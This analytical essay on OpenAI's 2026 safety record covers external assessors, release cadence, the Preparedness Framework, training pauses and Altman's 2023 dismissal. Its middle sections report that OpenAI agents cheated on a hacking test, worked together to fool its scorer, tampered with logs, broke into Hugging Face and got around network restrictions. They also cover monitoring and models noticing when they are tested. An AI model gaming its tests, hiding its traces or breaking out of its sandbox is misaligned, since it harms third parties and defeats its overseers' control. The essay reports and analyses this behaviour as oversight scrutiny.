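The last of these is hardly an independent assessment, because Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

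None of the four has the access Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides which requests for more access to grant. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, and they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can verify it independently. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who knows that something is wrong and remembers what happened to three colleagues in October will probably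 not ask for permission to discuss it with an assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". There is some reason to believe the last claim, because the terms have already improved. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it mostly had to test the model from outside, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR will now see records from training. Apollo has to accept redactions of confidential information, but OpenAI cannot demand them merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affected its conclusions.

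Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most capable and which no customer has had a chance to test. But it will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can take complaints there directly. This may prove more valuable than publicity, because it would give the committee a source of information about OpenAI that OpenAI does not control. The committee badly needed such a source in the summer of 2026.

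Six weeks is still very short. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages for about ten weeks before OpenAI told the public, so a six-week assessment could have begun after the messages started and ended before anyone understood what the agents were doing. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week assessment with a more complete one in early 2027, with deeper access, but they have not settled the details. None of the published plans includes checking how much compute OpenAI gives to alignment.

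## How fast does OpenAI release models, and when has it slowed down?

The longer OpenAI waits to release a model, the more time safety staff and outside assessors have to study it first. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for more than six months. In 2026 it released a new flagship model about every ten weeks, although it also stopped some of its training twice that year after AI agents escaped from their test environments.

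The main releases are as follows. A *system card* is the document in which a lab reports a model's safety tests and safeguards.

| Model | Release | Reported testing before release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | More than six months | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | One week for the most serious risks | 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – | 12 September 2024 |
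| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | – | 27 February 2025 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 5,000 hours of work | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | "Multiple weeks" | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 (in stages) | About four weeks after OpenAI's first warning | 3 September 2026 |
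| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 days for one outside tester | 17 November 2026 |

The table leaves out smaller updates, and a dash means there is no reliable figure. The last three card dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Fourteen months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, about four between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and little more than two between successive flagships in 2026. These gaps may overstate the acceleration, because OpenAI decides what counts as a new model. But the recent steps were not small. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its highest risk level for hacking in July, and GPT-6 Astra had reached that level by September.

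### How long does OpenAI test its models?

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI wrote that it then spent more than six months making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. In the meantime it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. During this period, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its search engine in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024 and then confirmed it.

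OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May 2024 launch date, according to employees who spoke to the Washington Post. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the system card, the first detailed account of the tests, 87 days after the release.

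In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got less than a week. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". METR wrote that it had tested o3 before its release "in a relatively short time". The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

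OpenAI's reply is partly right. A computer can put ten thousand standard questions to a model overnight, and a company can pay for more testing without taking more time. The 5,000 hours of testing OpenAI reported for GPT-5 would take 125 people one working week. But automated tests cover only what somebody has already thought of, and if it takes two months of experimenting with a model to notice that it can do something dangerous, hiring more people for one week may not help much.

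The most recent evidence is somewhat better for OpenAI. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help somebody get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' checks. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. With the filters on, every version refused all the requests. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. Testers with only a week might have found this problem too, but OpenAI would hardly have had time to fix it and let them check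 the fix.

### Why does OpenAI release models gradually?

OpenAI releases successive models so that it and society can learn from their use, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the systems before the jump would teach people little, and a lab could only practise by treating them as more dangerous than they were. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first refused to release in full.

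OpenAI now thinks the first AGI will be one in a long series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, a lab makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models "aids rather than opposes safety". Suppose AI's abilities rise from 10 to 100, and at 30 it can imitate people's voices well on the phone. If a lab releases a model every ten points, banks face voice scams at 30 and can change their security checks before anything worse comes along. If the lab keeps its models secret until the last one, banks face voice scams and the problems from the seven later steps all at once.

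There is some evidence for this. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, nine months late, it had found no strong evidence of misuse, so its fears had been exaggerated, and only use could show that. OpenAI's own tests also failed to catch the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which users noticed within days. And OpenAI seems to get better at protecting its models with each release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in about ten weeks, although GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and attackers can keep trying.

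All of this shows that labs learn from releasing models, but not that the world is safer than it would be with fewer releases. Labs can also learn a good deal without a public release, as OpenAI did from SecureBio. ChatGPT taught the world a lot about chatbots, but as a side effect it started a rush among OpenAI's competitors that has not ended.

The argument is also about the size of the steps, not the time between them. If OpenAI releases a better model every ten weeks, the banks have ten weeks to change their checks. Perhaps they can manage that, but schools, courts and parliaments cannot. A company that was serious about giving society time to adapt would want small steps with long gaps between them, but OpenAI's releases have become more frequent.

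### Where does gradual release fail?

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and can correct it. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot, but nobody could withdraw a virus engineered with a chatbot's help. A developer also cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after publishing them. OpenAI accepts much of this. It wrote that the risks of some future models might outweigh the benefits, in which case it might restrict a model to trusted users or release what the AI had made instead of the AI itself. It also warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

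Gradual release does not help if the danger arises inside the lab, because the public cannot adapt to a model it has never seen. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI system that no customer could use solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

In July 2026, agents taking part in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face from the company's research computers. Years of releasing models had taught OpenAI to protect itself from its customers, but the safeguards on its products did not apply to this test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in place on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

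### What does the Preparedness Framework require?

OpenAI's rules for such risks are in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The revised version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI looks for what it calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. There are two thresholds:

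- A model is *High* if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping a novice to produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it.
- A model is *Critical* if it could open up new routes to severe harm that nobody has had before. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards while it is still developing the model, since such a model may be dangerous before any customer touches it.

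For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them.

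The thresholds do not limit how capable a model may be. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. It released the model two days later because it had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to do more work before release, but OpenAI judges for itself when it has done enough, which is very different from the shared limits it proposed in November.

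The 2025 revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

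There is a sensible reason for such a clause. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, OpenAI protects hardly anybody by refusing to release its own, and loses customers to that company. But every lab can reason the same way. Suppose the careless model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%. A second model with similar abilities might raise it only to 3.2%, which its developer could honestly call a small increase, and a third developer could honestly say the same. The industry would then end up only slightly more careful than its least careful member.

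The condition about a public announcement is therefore the most valuable part, since outsiders would at least know if OpenAI loosened its requirements. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any such adjustment so far, and in the summer of 2026 it made its requirements stricter.

### What did the Hugging Face break-in show?

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on their hacking test within four hours. They then spent days working together on how to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with the logs. METR concluded that the agents' main motive for attacking Hugging Face was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

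This is less frightening than an escape attempt would have been, but it is worrying in a different way, because none of the agents needed a strange or hostile goal. Training rewards a model for scoring well, and hundreds of agents tried to score better by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The attack fits the argument about instrumental convergence fairly well, since breaking into another company was useful even for the ordinary goal of a better score.

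One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the cooperation was a surprise, and called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Altman told Fortune it was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents acted on the internet without permission. Some affected government websites in the US and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

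California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Much of the case may depend on whether the attack was foreseeable. Nobody had seen hundreds of AI agents do this before, which helps OpenAI, but its staff had noticed the agents' message board in May and suspicious activity in June.

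### What did 1,134 AI workers ask for?

On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI discovered the attack, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller AI labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit signed it.

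The signatories worried that AI doing AI research might improve AI so quickly that people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this kind of research.

The signatories asked for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The request is modest, which probably explains why so many senior people could sign it. It is also sensible, because a slowdown that nobody can verify would mostly put the honest labs at a disadvantage. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

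Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among the people building AI that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Altman said that week that he had discussed the need to slow down. But at about the same time, OpenAI did slow down alone, stopping part of its training for two weeks from late July. It did not tell the public until 18 August.

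### What did OpenAI stop in July and August?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the first pause covered. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could safely resume. OpenAI did not mention stopping pretraining, the earlier and very expensive stage in which a model learns to predict text. The largest reinforcement-learning run it had planned stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones continued.

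The reason for the pause is a little unclear, but the attack looks like the main cause, and Astra looks like a reason for the longer delays that followed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also pointed to Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. But OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the attack to harden its systems, and it did not warn that Astra might be Critical until 7 August, when the two-week pause was over or nearly over.

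Those delays partly kept a promise. Fortune noted that the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development once it reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI followed this loosely, pausing only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security standards. Even so, this may have been the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Customers got Astra less than four weeks after the first warning, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that only a limited set of organisations had access on the first day.

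OpenAI used the time to isolate its tests more strictly from the internet and from each other. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors detect what looks like a serious breach, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is much more than it would have needed to use if it cared only about its image.

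OpenAI also built a test based on the attack, in which models were given extremely hard hacking problems and could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but less so than it first appears, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Astra's system card has a section on models that reason about how they are being graded. The Hugging Face attack was also widely known in AI by September, so Astra may have recognized a test that resembled it.

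### Why did OpenAI pause again in September?

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki published a blog post called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution" and that he worried nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising so fast, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs agreed on shared safety standards.

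Outlook Business quotes Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is a remarkable admission from OpenAI's chief scientist, but he did not say how long "much longer" was. A lab could agree with him and still continue at maximum speed for another few months.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task got round the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. After the incident but before OpenAI made it public, Altman made his case for human control to the UN Security Council. OpenAI published the incident on 25 September and announced that it had again paused the training of its most advanced models.

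The incident mattered because the agent got out at all, though sending questions to a chatbot is far less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that no single failure would defeat its new network controls, and now it had to admit that the incident "exposed a gap" in them. Kahn also reported that Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

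The second pause was broader than the first in one way. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that the company had stopped all inference for its most capable models, meaning that it had stopped running them internally as well as training them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. On 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use, but barred internet access while training frontier models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates the escape to 2 September, which would make the pause nearly three times as long, but this seems to be a mistake because OpenAI gave the date as 20 September.

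The eleven-day pause in training may have been too short. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them look, but it would have been safer to restart training only after they had done so.

### Did the pace change, or only the language?

In 2023 Altman signed a document that treated stopping superintelligence as nearly impossible. But in September 2026 he told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless the company could make a credible case that people could monitor and control the model.

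A change is much harder to see in the releases. GPT-6 Astra was released 69 days after the preview of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. Each interval contains one of the pauses, and both are only slightly longer than the roughly two months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. On 7 October, six days after it resumed training, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of two smaller models. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California sued, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the model in the usual way, as better at professional work and cheaper to run. Not every delay was OpenAI's choice, since Nolan reported that US officials had held up the full release of GPT-5.6.

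Release dates may be a poor measure of a slowdown, because a lab trains a model months before it sells it. A pause in August might delay a product the following spring. The run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's complaint that the September pause hurt it competitively is believable, because 11 days is a long time when a new model comes out every 75 days. OpenAI probably lost several weeks of work on its most advanced models in 2026, and it probably would not have given up those weeks in 2024.

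But OpenAI has not moved its main target. In October 2025, Altman said the company wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal and was still aiming for the second. Its models seem to be on course for that. In July, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it by November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

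The next threshold is Critical, and in the 2025 version of the Framework one sign of it is an AI that can do research better than the best human scientists. An automated AI researcher is not quite the same thing, but it is uncomfortably close. So OpenAI plans to build, within about 16 months, a system that may well belong in its most dangerous category, even though its chief scientist thinks nobody knows how to align or monitor such systems well enough. Building such a system is also the kind of research that the 1,134 signatories wanted a way to slow down.

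If people could trust its work, an automated researcher might be the best way to solve alignment in time, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped. But it would also make AI more capable, and would probably do that more easily than it would solve alignment, because it is simpler to check whether a model scores higher than whether it is honest.

OpenAI did slow down, but only by weeks, and only after something had gone wrong. In both pauses, it stopped because its agents had escaped, and it restarted once it thought it had fixed the security flaw. That is what a responsible company should do, and it is more than OpenAI had done before. Slowing down because AI is advancing too fast, as Pachocki recommended, would mean holding back a model when nothing had gone wrong, or giving up the date in March 2028. OpenAI does not seem to have done either.

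## Does Altman's belief in a merge explain what OpenAI did?

Altman has written about a merge since before OpenAI existed. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team far less compute than it had seemed to promise, released new models more and more often, and invested in a company that wants to connect brains to AI. These facts don't show that Altman neglected safety because he expected humans and AI to become one team anyway. A chief executive can believe something for years without the company acting on it, and people with very different beliefs can run a company in the same way.

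### What would count as a trace?

Any of the following would connect the belief to a decision:

- The people who made the decision gave the belief as a reason. For example, Altman might have told a colleague that alignment researchers could manage with fewer chips because people would soon be merging with AI.
- OpenAI's conduct changed when the belief did.
- OpenAI did something that a believer in the merge would do and that an ordinary AI company would not.

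A private email would be the most convincing evidence that Altman's belief in a merge influenced OpenAI, since he is unlikely to have brought up brain implants to impress a colleague. A change in conduct is weaker evidence, because a company's circumstances often change at the same time as its leader's opinions. Odd conduct is strong evidence only if a thorough search has turned up no other good explanation.

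### The belief gives reasons for both caution and speed

If Altman fears a conflict between two species, as he did in 2017, he should want to know before AI becomes powerful whether it cares about people. He should therefore spend heavily on alignment and hold models back until he knows. If he instead expects a slow and manageable merge, as he did in 2025, each new model is one more small step in a process that began with the smartphone, and he has no special reason to delay it.

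Altman's belief that nobody can stop AI also gives him a reason to move fast if he thinks it matters who builds it first, as he did. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This email is the kind of private evidence that could link a belief to what OpenAI did, and it helps to explain why OpenAI exists. But many people believe AI is unstoppable without wanting to merge with it.

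Some version of Altman's belief in a merge fits whatever OpenAI does. His fear of conflict could explain why OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023, and his confidence in a gradual merge could explain why it dissolved the team in May 2024. But something must have changed in those ten months for OpenAI to do one and then the other. There is no sign that Altman's view of the merge changed, but OpenAI's board had tried to remove him, with the help of the man who led the team.

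Altman's views had changed by 2026, when he came to think that labs could limit AI. OpenAI's conduct changed that year too, and it twice stopped training its most advanced models. But it first did so after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Altman set out his stricter standard for training in September, after that pause. Explaining the standard to Fortune, he said of AI's benefits that "we will not put the world in harm's way to get there". The attack can explain both the first pause and much of his new tone.

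### Competition and money

Competition with Google was a factor from OpenAI's founding. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI when he and Altman agreed to build something safer. He said OpenAI essentially came about because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's. On this account, a quarrel over successionism helped to create OpenAI, but it was Musk who quarrelled with Page, and he opposed successionism.

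Competition gives a company an obvious reason to shorten its tests and use its chips for the next model. It explains the promise of 20% of compute less well, since a company that cared only about winning would not have made that promise. But labs also compete for researchers, many of whom worry about safety, and a large promise may have helped OpenAI recruit and keep them.

OpenAI also needed far more money than its founders had expected. In 2017 its software beat top players at the video game Dota 2, which convinced the founders that better AI would take much more compute. In an email that July, published by OpenAI, Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of it. According to Altman's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk stopped his quarterly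 donations of $5 million after failing to get control of a planned for-profit company. Altman and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that OpenAI could have raised the money as a charity, noting that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. That is less than a quarter of what Microsoft put in. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, made a better objection when she testified that commercial products needed that much compute but the mission did not necessarily need it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had watched the company become less interested in research and more in products.

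The need for revenue explains the shortage of compute for alignment very well. Using chips to answer customers' questions earns money this month, while using them for experiments on controlling superintelligence may never earn any. Salib (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, days after the Superalignment team closed. He argued that Leike and Sutskever had no need to exaggerate the danger to keep their jobs, since they could easily have found equally well-paid work making AI more capable, and that OpenAI was unlikely to have solved alignment in ten months. He concluded that either OpenAI had put profit before safety, or everyone who had left or lost a board seat over the matter was deluded.

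Salib's list is incomplete, because OpenAI might have thought the work would go better in other teams, or its leaders might have been fighting among themselves. But he could explain what happened without referring to Altman's opinions about humanity's future.

### Did Altman sincerely believe in gradual release?

The best evidence that Altman acted on his belief in a merge is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had originally planned to build its first chatbot on GPT-4. He and a few others began to worry that releasing a chat interface and GPT-4 together would be too much of a shock, because it would feel like a machine passing the Turing test by seeming human in conversation. He wanted to release the chatbot with the weaker GPT-3.5 first. Most of his colleagues thought this version wasn't very good, and many expected it to flop.

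A company that wanted only to impress people would have waited for the better model. Altman told this story more than two years later, when it reflected well on him, but he had defended the release in similar terms in 2023. In the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he called the release a great public service and said OpenAI could instead have built its technology in private.

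Sincere belief in gradual release is enough to explain OpenAI's frequent releases, without belief in a merge. It does not explain why the Superalignment team was short of chips, since a lab can release models gradually and still fund alignment research. It also fits awkwardly with the launch of ChatGPT. Altman wanted society to have time to get used to AI, but Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

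### Why did the board dismiss Altman in November 2023?

Several people who worked with Altman thought this was typical of how he ran the company. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two were Altman and Brockman.

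Sutskever confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had given a fuller account under oath in October 2025, much of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The three independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in a self-deleting email. The memo's first page accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". Sutskever didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

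Others made the same complaints. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley said that his behaviour caused repeated crises and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Toner described a pattern that included "his resistance of board oversight", rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reported.

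Altman's dismissal lasted only days. McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever also signed it, and later said he had done so to save the company.

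On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. He testified that he had been "willing to run back into the burning building", but only if a stable new board that "would work with me" replaced the old one. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the previous board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct had not required it to remove him.

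This account is compatible with the former directors' concerns about safety. McCauley testified that they doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the early use of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. The directors may have worried that Altman would not tell them if a model was dangerous, even if they did not think any particular model was.

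The clearest and most disputed example is the accusation in Sutskever's memo that Altman misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He had got the story from Murati, along with most or all of his screenshots, and had not checked it with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

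Altman denied deceiving anyone and put the episode down to "misunderstandings". He said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Some of his accusers had their own reasons to fault him, since they lost their board seats when he returned in 2023. But when Sutskever testified, he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by calling its chief executive a liar.

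If the accusations are even half true, they offer a simple explanation of the compute pledge. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. A leader with this habit might promise one team a fifth of the company's chips and let other teams keep expecting to use them. He could do this without holding any view about the merge, or even intending to break his word.

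### Does anyone mention the merge?

The word "merge" comes up repeatedly in Sutskever's deposition, but it refers to a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. The directors discussed this with Anthropic's leaders on the weekend after the dismissal, and practical obstacles soon ended it. Sutskever recalled that Toner had supported it most. She denied this and said no director had supported it in the way he remembered, according to Marketing AI Institute.

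Altman's idea of a merge does not seem to appear in any of the evidence about OpenAI's safety decisions. The people who wanted him removed had a year to collect their reasons and a 52-page document in which to present them. If they had thought he was neglecting alignment because he hoped to merge his mind with a machine, they would have had good reason to tell the board.

His fellow founders Brockman and Sutskever had asked about his motives much earlier. On 20 September 2017, they wrote to Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", in an email reproduced in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*. A cost function is what an AI system tries to minimise during training, so they meant that they did not know what he wanted. They could not see why being chief executive mattered so much to him. They also asked whether AGI was truly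 his main motivation and how it related to his political goals, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reported. Altman explained at the trial that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

Altman published *The Merge* less than three months after this email. Two of the people who knew him best were trying to work out what he wanted, and the motive they came up with was political. They may have been wrong, but if the merge had been an important reason for his decisions at OpenAI, they would probably have heard about it.

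Two books published in 2025 draw on many interviews with people around Altman. Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* presents him as a gifted dealmaker with an almost religious faith in technological progress, who sometimes moves too fast for his colleagues. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* compares the AI companies to colonial empires, which gather resources in the name of a grand mission. Hao reports that Sutskever told directors he did not think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI. Neither author cites the merge as a factor in Altman's dismissal. Both describe beliefs that could have affected what OpenAI did, such as faith in progress and in the mission, but these are much broader than a belief in merging.

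Sutskever's deposition also provides a small check on Hagey's reporting. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board to change, as she wrote. He disputed her report that he had expected employees to cheer at the news. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way, but they strongly objected.

The merge's absence from the court record is weaker evidence than it looks. Lawyers ask about what helps their side, and Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman had betrayed a charity. They would have gained little by attacking him for wanting to connect brains to computers, since their own client owns a company that does it. OpenAI's lawyers had no reason to bring it up either. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for Altman and that Musk said he would appeal, but the verdict does not establish Altman's motives. The merge's absence from the memo and the 2017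 email is stronger evidence, because Altman's colleagues wrote both before the lawsuit.

### How far should the evidence change anyone's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why some of this evidence matters much more than the rest. One takes the odds that something is true and multiplies them by how much likelier the evidence would be if it were true than if it were false:

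new odds = old odds × P(evidence if he holds the belief) / P(evidence if he does not)

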